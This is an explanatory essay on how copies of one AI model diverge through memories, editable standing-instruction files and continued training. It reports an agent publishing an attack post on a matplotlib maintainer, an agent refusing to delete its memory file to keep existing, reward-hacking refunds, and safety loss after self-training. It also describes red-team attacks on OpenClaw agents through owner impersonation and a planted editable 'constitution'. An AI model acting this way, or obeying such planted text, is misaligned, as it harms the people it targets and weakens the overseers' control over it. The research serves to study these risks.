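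The researchers compared each agent's choices with those it made without any memory. The degradation rate was the share of a scenario's critical settings that changed for the worse. Memories of a user with a bias such as impatience, thrift or risk tolerance produced rates between 0.38 and 0.83 in eight models. Neutral memories of the same length and style produced rates between 0.05 and 0.12, which rules out the mere presence of memories as the main cause.

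These figures measure how bad the effect can be, not how often it occurs in practice, because an AI system had rewritten the scenarios over four attempts to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. In a fairer test, Dabas and colleagues paired each scenario with memories from another scenario that had the same bias. The excess over neutral memories fell only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Much of the effect on GPT-5.4 therefore came from the close match between memory and task, including shared words.

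Of the experiments on memory, this one provides the most direct evidence about working priorities. Checking data quickly trades safety for speed, and the memories shifted that tradeoff in unrelated work. Suppose A's notes describe a manager who hates queues, while B's describe one who collects stamps. A might skip a safety check on an order that B would handle properly. A may simply be trying too hard to please its manager, which would not require a new aim.

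Dabas and colleagues examined the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to see how an irrelevant anecdote about the user's private life could have this effect. They ran the model with an explicit instruction, such as to favour speed, and again with the opposite instruction. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave them a direction that corresponds to the instruction. Anecdotes about an impatient user shifted the activations the same way. In 66 cases where a memory had led to a bad setting, the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, and the model chose the correct setting in 49 of them, so the anecdotes had worked partly like instructions.

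Memory software can make this confusion more likely. The three common systems the researchers tested often removed the personal context when they saved a preference, much as repeated rewriting removed the word "mild" in the spicy food example. A later session might read only that the user prefers speed, not that the preference was about novels.

The researchers also told GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each memory and ignore the irrelevant ones. Its degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The rate with neutral memories was 0.07, so about 60 per cent of the excess over that rate remained. The researchers didn't try a direct instruction about the setting, such as "always run the full check", which a manager would probably give. If such an instruction made A and B behave alike, their difference would be shallow, even though a general warning had not removed it.

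### Opinions that follow the reading

Copies with different histories will also have read different things. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, let them debate moral dilemmas and safety questions or read political texts of up to 80,000 words, and then asked the same questions again. They also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a view. The table gives the percentage of stated views and of actions that changed.

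| Model | Views after debate | Actions after debate | Views after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

An agent's stated views and its actions often don't change together. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions after debate much more often than its stated views, while DeepSeek did the reverse. During persuasion, stated views changed within the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A manager who only asked the copies about their views might therefore miss a change in their actions.

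Some of the change in actions may be ordinary variation between runs. When GPT-5 did its own research on a topic, only 1.7 per cent of its stated views changed but 9.9 per cent of its actions did, almost as many as after the long readings. The changes in stated views after reading are better evidence of a real effect, because they went in the political direction of the text. Two copies that read opposing books could therefore diverge in their stated views.

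Copying the relevant facts from one copy to the other might not make them agree again. Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question and found no consistent reduction in the shift in opinion. They attribute the shift to the general framing of the whole text. If they are right, copies could still disagree after a test that gives them the same facts, at least if the test covers only obviously relevant facts.

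The researchers asked their final questions immediately, with the debate or book still in the context, so they did not test how long the changes last. An office agent would lose a new opinion overnight unless its memory store preserved it.

### When a temporary goal outlasts its purpose

A purchasing agent might acquire a new aim by pursuing something useful for so long that it forgets what it was useful for. This kind of failure is usually called *goal drift*. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it occurs when a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task, or when one member of a team puts its role ahead of the team's purpose. For example, a verifier might insist so strictly on answers "beyond doubt" that it obstructs the work it is supposed to support.

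Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the test that later studies have followed. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with the goal of minimising carbon emissions. Their instructions were to make money first, as a means to that goal, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The test works much like outcome devaluation. Once the fund reaches that size, further profit serves no purpose, so an agent that keeps pursuing it has either formed a habit or adopted profit as an aim.

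Of the four models, all from 2024, GPT-4o mini drifted the most, and its drift was already substantial after a profit phase of 16 trading periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong companies in 240 runs, even after profit phases of up to 64 periods, though it kept a few old shares in the hardest conditions. All four models had more trouble selling their old shares than avoiding new shares in the wrong companies.

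To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' replies from the profit phase with meaningless sentences. The longer this history was, the more the agents failed at the real goal afterwards. Filling the same space with a single repeated token had much less effect. Meaningless sentences can't teach an agent to value profit, so the results point to the agents imitating their own earlier pattern of behaviour, which would make the drift a habit. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

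Newer models do better on the original test but can still pursue the wrong goal when they inherit the record of an agent that has drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues found almost no drift in seven newer models during 30 periods of pressure from messages favouring the other goal. But when each model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with that agent's whole record in the context, several continued in the wrong direction. After a longer simulation in which the goal also changed, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten periods.

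Most of the other models could name the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the shares they had inherited. Part of the failure therefore came from the unfinished work the previous agent left. Similarly, if B takes over A's project in an office, B would inherit A's notes and half-completed orders, and could continue A's drift without having drifted itself. As with the memory transplants, this would make the two copies more alike.

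Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model's own history could make it persist with an old goal. After an agent had spent 15 periods maximising profit, the researchers instructed it to minimise emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

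Here the behaviour continued after the instruction that caused it was gone, which is better evidence of entrenchment than the experiments where a misleading memory stayed in place. It still doesn't establish a local aim, because the agents were continuing a goal that someone had assigned them, and the models may not have detected the change in their instructions. The result may also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, most models recovered well from the record of a drifted agent, though the researchers did not report a reversal test there.

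### Drift towards values the model already has

If a model's trained values determine which way it drifts, its copies should tend to drift together. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing rule and a series of 12 programming tasks. For example, the rule might require them to export customer records without removing personal details. Comments in the code then gave reasons to break the rule. In other runs, the rule instead protected privacy and the comments recommended keeping the data useful.

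GPT-5 mini followed the rule to export full records when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time when comments favoured privacy. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, but neither model drifted much the other way when the comments argued for more useful data. In another test, the rule told agents to save time by skipping a security check, and GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

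Grok Code Fast 1 was also the exception on privacy. It broke the rule protecting personal details, and in some runs it told the user that it was exporting the records without anonymising them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the model may have had weaker safety training. The direction of drift can therefore differ between models, which fits the idea that the direction comes from the weights.

This suggests that copies of one model would drift in the same direction. Suppose a hundred copies each read a random mixture of arguments for and against privacy. If both kinds were equally effective, some copies would come to favour privacy more and others less, and the average might hardly change. If only the arguments for privacy worked, all the copies would come to favour it more, but at different speeds. The gap between them would grow at first, then shrink as the slower ones caught up.

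This prediction assumes that all the copies eventually encounter similar arguments. GPT-5 mini drifted towards privacy only after it read the comments, so a copy working on code without those comments might never change. The prediction also has limits, because the political texts in Geng and colleagues' experiment could move the same model in either direction. The prediction should hold best where training has given the model a strong preference.

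Simulated societies offer some further evidence of a shared direction. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played people with assigned values and talked to one another. Only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's characters changed in their values over their conversations, even by the stricter of two measures. But across all the models, the characters as a group expressed values more concerned with survival and security than their assigned profiles. The figure for individual drift may be low partly because the method compared each character's first two conversations with its full history, which included those two. The characters also had different assigned values, so the experiment is only an indirect guide to identical copies.

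### How to tell a shortcut from an aim

The service agent's refunds are probably the best place to look for a new aim, because two explanations fit what it did. It may have been repeating an action that its records showed as successful, as the agents studied by Xiong and colleagues did. Or it may have come to pursue high ratings, even at the company's expense. Shao and colleagues call the behaviour "reward hacking", which suggests the second explanation, but their tests can't distinguish it from the first. Three simple changes could:

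| Change | If it repeats a recorded success | If it pursues high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes refunds impossible | It returns to ordinary service | It offers vouchers or other favours |
| The agent learns that nobody will use the ratings | It goes on offering refunds | It stops |
| The agent moves to writing reports, which readers rate | It writes normal reports | It tells readers what they want to hear |

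None of the memory experiments made these changes. Even if an agent behaved as in the right-hand column, it would still have to put ratings ahead of its assigned work to show that its aims had changed, and other copies might share the new aim. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to repeat the 100-round run many times from the same starting point and follow each copy long enough to tell those that never learn the shortcut from those that learn it late.

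Testing for entrenchment would need a separate experiment. Researchers could delete the record of the rewarded refund, keep everything else the agent had stored since, and see whether it still gave away money. If it did, later notes must have been sustaining the behavior without the original memory. Herd's example also remains untested, because none of these studies let an agent reach its own conclusion about who counts as a person, store it, and then face a choice in which acting on that conclusion would make it do its assigned work less well.

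## What happens when agents edit their own standing instructions?

An agent reads its *standing-instruction file* at the start of every session to learn who it is and how to act. Many agents can edit this file, so they can turn a lesson from one event into a rule for all their later work. Two copies of one model can therefore end up following different rules.

### Why an instruction differs from a memory

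OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its instructions and memories as plain text files in one folder. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), it loads some of these files on every turn, including AGENTS.md, which holds its operating rules, and SOUL.md, which describes its personality. It loads MEMORY.md, a list of lasting facts and decisions, only in private conversations. It also keeps daily logs and has to search for the older ones. The agent can edit all of these files.

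An ordinary memory affects the agent only when the agent or the software retrieves it, which often didn't happen in the Continual-ARC puzzles. A line in a standing file reaches the agent every time.

Standing files are also worded differently from memories. A memory usually records a fact, such as "Harlow cut its price when I asked", and the agent still has to decide how to act on it. A standing file contains commands and self-descriptions, such as "you never accept a first offer", which leave less to decide. OpenClaw advises users to put operating rules in AGENTS.md and voice, stance and style in SOUL.md. For the Hermes agent, Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* recommends keeping facts and the user's preferences in memory. These divisions work only if the agent files each lesson in the right place.

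Standing instructions also shape the agent's future memories. AGENTS.md contains the conventions for keeping records, so an edit there can change what the agent writes down and what it reads back. Let $s_t$ be the standing file at the start of session $t$. With the memory store $m_t$, task $x_t$ and reply $y_t$ as before, and $E$ for the editing step, the loop becomes

$$c_t=\big(s_t,\,R(s_t,m_t,x_t)\big),\qquad m_{t+1}=W(s_t,m_t,x_t,y_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=E(s_t,m_t,x_t,y_t)$$

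The file enters every context directly, and it also influences retrieval, note-taking and its own next version.

### One edit over three sessions

Suppose copies A and B in the purchasing department each ask Harlow for a discount on Monday, and each gets 4 per cent. B saves an ordinary memory that Harlow cut its price when asked. A adds a line to its standing file: "You are a tough negotiator. Never accept a first offer." The copies had the same experience and differ only in where they stored the lesson. A's new line could take effect on the next turn in OpenClaw, but Nous Research explains that Hermes would not apply it until the next session.

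On Tuesday, both copies order printer paper from another supplier. B's search for notes about paper doesn't bring up Harlow, so B accepts the quote. A haggles, saves 6 euros and gets the paper two days later than B. A records that it held firm and got a better price, but leaves out the delay because its instructions focus its attention on price.

On Wednesday, the warehouse urgently needs a new pump. A reads its instruction again, along with Tuesday's record, which seems to confirm it. It haggles and the supplier gives in, so A changes the line to "Never accept a first offer, even on urgent orders." B pays the asking price and gets its pump a day earlier than A. Within three sessions, A has turned a fact about one supplier into a general habit and then into a new working priority, a different balance between cost and speed. If the manager now deleted the line, A might not return to its old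 behaviour, because its records of successful haggling would remain.

This example shows how a difference could grow, but not how often that happens. The OpenLife agents also rewrote their self-descriptions, but two OpenClaw deployments from February 2026 show in more detail what such files contain and who changes them.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reported at the time that the agent had since posted an apology but was still submitting code to other projects.

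In a post about the case, Shambaugh (2026) reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where the library's developers share code. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, although a person could still have been sending it instructions.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's post about this, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes the operator's statement. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment", to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, though one line of the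 statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not". After the backlash, the operator only told the agent to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack.

The operator had also switched the agent between models from several companies, so MJ Rathbun was not a copy of any single model. Any character it kept through these switches was probably in its files. The operator published the agent's SOUL.md. The original text was probably close to *SOUL.md* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's default file that another user saved in March.

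| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "You're becoming someone" | "Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | The agent may have them | The agent should have strong ones and stop hedging |
| Being challenged | No instruction | "Don't stand down" |
| Public actions | Be careful, and ask first when in doubt | No instruction |
| Conduct | Treat access to the user's life with respect | "Don't be an asshole", and don't leak private information |
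| Free speech | No instruction | Always support it |
| Editing the file | "This file is yours to evolve" | The same |

The lack of a warning about public actions may have mattered as much as the added lines. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* now tells agents to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, but it still invites them to rewrite the file.

### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

The operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added to the file or changed, and the agent's own account was no clearer: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The agent had spent some time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on and might have picked up ideas there.

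In the AI Incident Database post, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction. This figure covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative file and then neglected the agent. The spelling mistakes in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look human, and an operator has a reason to play down their own part. Or the agent may have made its file more combative through repeated edits. The default text includes an invitation to edit the file, and many of the lines resemble AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some lines and the agent added others.

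He puts the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent. The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours, and may have invented the whole account, including the file. He gives the remaining 5 per cent to the possibility that a person was pretending to be an AI agent.

The spelling mistakes suggest that a human wrote two of the lines, but "Don't stand down" is spelled correctly and could have come from either the operator or the agent. An edit history would show who wrote it. Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator published only a final version. If the agent added that line after earlier disputes with maintainers, it did much the same as copy A did with its haggling. If the operator wrote it on the first day, the case shows only that an agent acted on an aggressive description of itself.

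Even that second conclusion needs a comparison to support it. Researchers could give the same model the same rejected code 100 times with the default file and 100 times with MJ Rathbun's, then count how often it attacks the maintainer in each condition. Under any of these explanations, the case is weak evidence of a new aim, because the agent's job was to get code accepted and publicly shaming the maintainer may have been a bad way of doing it.

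### What 707 edits changed

Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, kept much better records of the deployment that Shapira and colleagues describe. Six OpenClaw agents had email, a chat server and their own machines, while 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) follows three of the agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, over 22 days. They made 707 edits to text files in 335 sessions, about two per session, and 71 of those edits were to MEMORY.md.

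Besides instructions and memories, the total includes daily logs, task systems and long essays, such as a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook by Ash and a joint essay by Doug and Mira on how autonomous agents think. Bau Lab presents these essays as the agents' own idea. But Shapira and colleagues found that the agents very rarely pursued plans without detailed instructions, and that people initiated most of their actions. Many of the edits may therefore reflect what people asked for.

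Doug and Mira are the agents most like the two copies in the purchasing department. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner, but they worked on separate machines with separate files. In the introductions on Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*, Doug appears as a sceptic who suspects that an AI's identity is only a difference in behaviour on top of a shared model. Mira's introduction is mostly about handling email and writing to everyone in the lab until somebody told it to stop. This suggests that their self-descriptions diverged, but human collaborators may have helped write the introductions. To find out, someone would have to compare the two SOUL.md files on the first and last days, because edit counts aren't enough.

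The two agents behaved differently at least once, when a researcher separately asked each of them to move a file and Doug refused while Mira complied. Sampling alone could produce one such disagreement. Nobody had told them to coordinate, but when they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. They then agreed on a more cautious policy, so communication reduced the difference in this case.

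The edits with the clearest effects came from outsiders. One researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash had already refused this person, it detected the impersonation because the account's ID number had not changed. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the impostor as its owner. It then overwrote its files, took a new name and gave the impostor administrative access. Bau Lab reports that two versions of MEMORY.md from the attack, written ten minutes apart, both gave the agent's name as "Amber". Ash got its old name back in a later session.

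Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in Ash's memory file. The document stayed on a website where the researcher could edit it, and the researcher added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

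The link was stored as an ordinary memory, and Ash followed the new rules after someone reminded it to check the document. So a memory can work as a standing instruction if the agent treats what it finds there as a command. An organisation that protects only its copies' instruction files would leave this route open.

### Which self does a model prefer?

A self-description could become hard to change if the agent comes to prefer it. In 2026, researchers tested for such preferences by giving 15 models a description of what they were, then asking them to rate a switch to each of several alternatives on a scale from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive).

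Models' average preference scores were positive for descriptions that identified them with their weights (+0.59) or with their character, meaning their stable pattern of behaviour (+0.58), and negative for a list of rules with little about what they were (−0.96). When the researchers added contradictions to the weights description, such as calling all running copies both one entity and completely separate entities, its score fell to −1.72. A paraphrase of the original weights description scored almost the same as the original, so the models were responding to the meaning rather than the exact words.

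A second experiment offered 13 models six coherent identities. When the models started with only a name and the words "an AI assistant", 11 of the 13 liked the character identity best. The instance identity, which here meant a single conversation, was the least popular overall. But models assigned the instance identity rated it 4.95 out of 5, almost exactly as high as models assigned the character identity rated theirs. Models chose their current identity as their favourite 75 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on which of the six they had.

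Two copies with identical weights but different self-descriptions might therefore each prefer their own. A follow-up experiment with five models found that models can prefer their own self-description even when it is incoherent. Every incoherent self-description was less popular than its coherent version when offered as an alternative, but models that started with an incoherent one gave it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups.

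GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this effect because both always preferred the identity they had. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Grok often pointed them out in the alternatives but overlooked them in its own description. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away, for instance as a productive tension, though only in the description it had started with.

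An agent reviewing its instructions might therefore keep a self-edit that contradicts the rest of the file, especially if the model is less capable. However, these ratings came from single conversations in which models gave up nothing by stating a preference, and training strongly influences how models talk about themselves. The experiments did not test whether a model would act to keep its description.

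### Would a copy protect its memory?

What happens when a copy edits its own standing instructions depends partly on what it takes itself to be. The identity experiments used "instance" to mean one conversation. A copy that keeps its own memory for months is closer to another option in those experiments, the model together with its memory, tools and social surroundings.

| What the agent identifies with | What deleting its memory file would destroy |
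|---|---|
| Its weights | Nothing, because the weights are stored elsewhere |
| Its character | Little, unless the file holds part of that character |
| The current conversation | Little, because the conversation will end anyway |
| The model with its memory and surroundings | Part of the agent itself |

Identifying with its memory gives an agent a reason to resist deletion only if it also values its own continuation more than obeying whoever ordered the deletion. An agent could also protect its memory without any view about its identity, because it needs the notes to do its job. For example, a copy that handles purchasing and backs up two years of supplier records before a reset may be doing what a careful employee would do.

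The best observation on this point comes from Shapira and colleagues, who describe how a researcher exploited the guilt of an agent called Ash over naming people in a public post. Ash removed the names from its memory and promised to leave the chat server. It also offered to delete MEMORY.md entirely, but then refused, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". It kept refusing after another agent argued that wiping a memory does not end an identity.

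There are more ordinary explanations for this than self-protection. Ash also called the demand disproportionate, and the person making it was not its owner. When an impostor posed as the owner, Ash let that person wipe or rewrite all its files. When the real owner told it to stay on the server, it dropped its promise to leave. Ash therefore seems to have cared less about its memory than about obeying whoever it took for its owner.

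Ash's language may also have come from its instructions. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md describes the agent's files as its memory and adds, "They're how you persist." If Ash still had that line, its refusal may have repeated the file's description of it. The identity experiments did not include Kimi K2.5, the model Ash ran on, so there is no measure of which self it would have preferred without those instructions.

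A direct test would give many copies of one model the same memory file but different self-descriptions, then have a verified owner order each copy to delete the file. In half the runs, the copy would already have finished its work and have no further use for the file. If copies that identify with their memory still refused or made secret backups in those runs, and copies that identify with their weights did not, then identifying with memory would be giving copies a reason to protect the file.

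## What changes when experience alters the model's weights?

Deleting a copy's memory file removes everything it has learnt from its work only if its weights have stayed the same. Some systems keep training a model on its own work after release. Two copies trained separately this way can behave differently even with identical notes, instructions and surroundings.

### How learned weights differ from notes

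So far the weights $\theta$ have been the fixed part of an agent's loop. With training on the job they change too, in many small steps of the form

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its new training examples. The gradient $\nabla L_t$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction.

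If copy A has a note that Harlow was late in August because of a flood, a manager can find the note and correct or delete it. If A instead trains on the emails about that delivery, each email slightly shifts a huge number of weights that A also uses for all its other work, so there is no separate record of the flood to delete.

A note affects the model's output only when it is in the context, but the weights affect every token. Training A on supplier emails could therefore change how it writes a report or responds to a dangerous request. The models that turned "evil" after training on insecure code are an extreme example.

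Training also changes how a copy interprets its notes. Suppose A and B both read that Harlow has offered a 4 per cent discount. A, which has trained on hundreds of successful negotiations, treats the offer as an opening bid, while B accepts it. They then record different outcomes. The copies might therefore still behave differently even if they share their notes.

Many systems confine the training to an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers added to the frozen original weights. In the common type called LoRA, a large table of weights $W_0$ becomes

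$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,UV$$

where $U$ has only $r$ columns, $V$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights and $r=32$, the adapter has 256,000 numbers against the table's 16 million. Removing it restores the original model exactly, but takes away everything the adapter has learnt, good and bad.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

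In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system called SEAL around such adapters. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a short factual passage and writes a list of its implications, which the researchers call a *self-edit*. The software trains an adapter on the passage and the list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The model also practises writing useful self-edits. It writes five for each of 50 passages, and the software trains a separate adapter on each self-edit and tests it. The researchers then train the model to write more like the best of the five, and repeat the process once. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, lists SEAL's settings for a single passage as $r=32$, $\alpha=64$ and ten passes over the training data.

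The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's list, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's list, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

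Nearly all the improvement came from the added list, since training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. What a copy learns therefore depends heavily on how it rewrites its experience. Two copies could read the same report about Harlow, write different lists and end up with different weights. SEAL's practice phase relies on this variation, because choosing the best of five self-edits only helps if some work better than others.

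Two copies that learn the same facts in opposite orders might also remember different ones. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages, updated its weights after each one, and retested it on all the earlier passages. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually declined, although they did not collapse. This problem is known as *catastrophic forgetting*, and it does not affect written notes, which keep their wording until someone rewrites them.

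SEAL is not yet ready to let an office agent train itself. Its practice phase requires questions with known answers, which a purchasing department rarely has. These experiments also tested factual recall and puzzle solving rather than priorities or aims.

### Safety scores after self-training

Forgetting is more serious if it weakens the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Besides the memory experiments, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves with a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming problems, solves them, and learns from whether its solutions work when run, without being given any harmful material.

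The researchers compared each of four models with its starting version. The first three columns give the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests, and the last gives the percentage of malicious-code requests that the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not reported |
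| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 comparisons went in the same direction. Some individual differences are small. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a fall of 4.5 points amounts to 18 requests. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, so its falls of 6 to 9 points are far too large to be chance. The malicious-code results are the most striking, with the 7B Coder model going from refusing about 50 of 160 requests to refusing one.

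These models were not very safe to begin with, so the figures may not apply to a commercial model with much more safety training. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also became less safe after it was trained with a different method on tasks in invented environments.

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on two 7B models for 200 training steps and tested their safety every ten steps. It declined gradually throughout. In the memory experiment, an agent's behaviour was stable until it learned a bad shortcut from one rewarded refund. The difference makes sense, because a training step changes the weights only slightly, while a single new memory can change the context completely. But the training curves are smoothed, which would blur a sudden drop, and the two experiments used different models and tests.

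If the contrast holds, a shortcut like the refunds would make copies differ until the slower ones learned it too, while copies that each lost a little caution with every training step would stay fairly similar as they all became less safe. Such common drift is plausible because the change went in the same direction in all four models, though the researchers didn't train several copies of one model to check.

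SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, showed the clearest change in behaviour. Another model sets its training tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. Before this training, SEAgent explicitly refused harmful requests and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it did neither. When a user asked for help hiding a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten viewers, the trained agent opened an image editor and typed a caption.

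The share of 140 test cases in which SEAgent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Greater skill could explain part of the rise, because an agent that gets better at using a computer will also complete more harmful tasks. But another model that rated the agent's intentions also found more unsafe ones in most categories. Unsafe actions did become less common in the cases involving CAPTCHAs.

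One Absolute Zero model's HarmBench score had fallen from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent, and further safety training raised it to 62.75 per cent, recovering 13 of the 18 lost safe answers. As in the memory experiments, a weaker habit of refusing is enough to explain these results, without supposing that the model gained a new aim.

### LifeMem: one adapter for each agent

Training simulated people separately has given them visibly different weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, built LifeMem to make such simulations more varied. They simulated 100 people from a British survey that had questioned the same households in 15 rounds. Each simulated person had a profile, a searchable record of life events and its own adapter.

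All 100 adapters started with identical weights. After each wave, the software trained each adapter on what had happened to its person, such as a new job or a move, along with four examples from earlier waves to reduce forgetting. The adapters of the Llama 3.1 8B agents, plotted as points on a two-dimensional map, started close together and spread further apart over successive waves.

Other results show that the adapters also affected the agents' answers, which does not follow from a distance between weights alone. The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the agents' survey answers with those of the real people; a lower value means a closer match. For Llama, the divergence was 3.45 with the full system, 5.09 without the adapters and 4.76 without the searchable record. Two other models also did worse when either part was removed.

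LifeMem comes close to the case of copies A and B, because every agent started from the same base model and adapter. However, the researchers deliberately trained each agent to resemble a different person, and they measured survey answers. They did not train several adapters on the same life, which would have shown how much of the variation among agents came from randomness in training.

There is therefore little direct evidence that separately trained copies acquire lasting aims. Shao and colleagues measured safety in single trained versions of different models, and LifeMem measured opinions in many versions of one model. A better test would be to train 20 adapters on different purchasing records and another 20 on the same records, randomly shuffled for each adapter. Each copy would then handle new purchase orders without notes. If one copy still favoured Harlow in ways that interfered with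 its assigned work, and another copy began doing the same after receiving the first copy's adapter, the preference would be in the weights.

### What happens if copies train apart and then average?

An organisation might let its copies train separately during the week and merge their weights on Sunday. The mathematics comes from *federated learning*, a way to train one model on data that stay on many phones or in many hospitals. In the standard method, called federated averaging, every copy starts a round with the same weights and takes $K$ training steps on its own data. As *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) sets out, a server then replaces the shared weights with the mean of the $N$ results:

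$$\theta^{\text{new}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i^{(K)}$$

If the copies train on different data, each moves towards the weights that best suit its own data. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this *client drift* and show that it makes training slower and less stable. It happens even when every copy takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step, so random sampling alone doesn't explain it.

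A one-number model shows how the gap grows. Let $w$ be the most a copy will pay, in euros, to get an order a day sooner. (A real model has no single weight for this.) A's past orders fit a value of 200 best, and B's fit 50. Let the losses be

$$L_A(w)=\frac h2(w-200)^2,\qquad L_B(w)=\frac h2(w-50)^2$$

where $h$ sets how strongly the data pull. Each training step moves a copy a fraction $\eta h$ of the remaining way to its own best value. If that fraction is one tenth and both copies start at $w_0$, then after $K$ steps

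$$w_A=200+0.9^K(w_0-200),\qquad w_B=50+0.9^K(w_0-50)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

$$w_A-w_B=(1-0.9^K)\times(200-50)$$

The gap is proportional to the difference between the two best values, and it grows with the number of steps until it is nearly as large as that difference. Starting from 100 euros, the copies reach these values just before they average:

| Steps between averages | A | B | Gap |
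|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 95 | 15 |
| 5 | 141 | 80 | 61 |
| 10 | 165 | 67 | 98 |
| 50 | 199 | 50 | 149 |

Averaging after ten steps sets both copies to 116 euros. Ten steps later they are 98 euros apart again, because the gap doesn't depend on their shared starting value. Over many rounds the average moves towards 125, but the copies separate again after each one. A manager who checked them only on Sunday evenings, right after averaging, would therefore miss the divergence.

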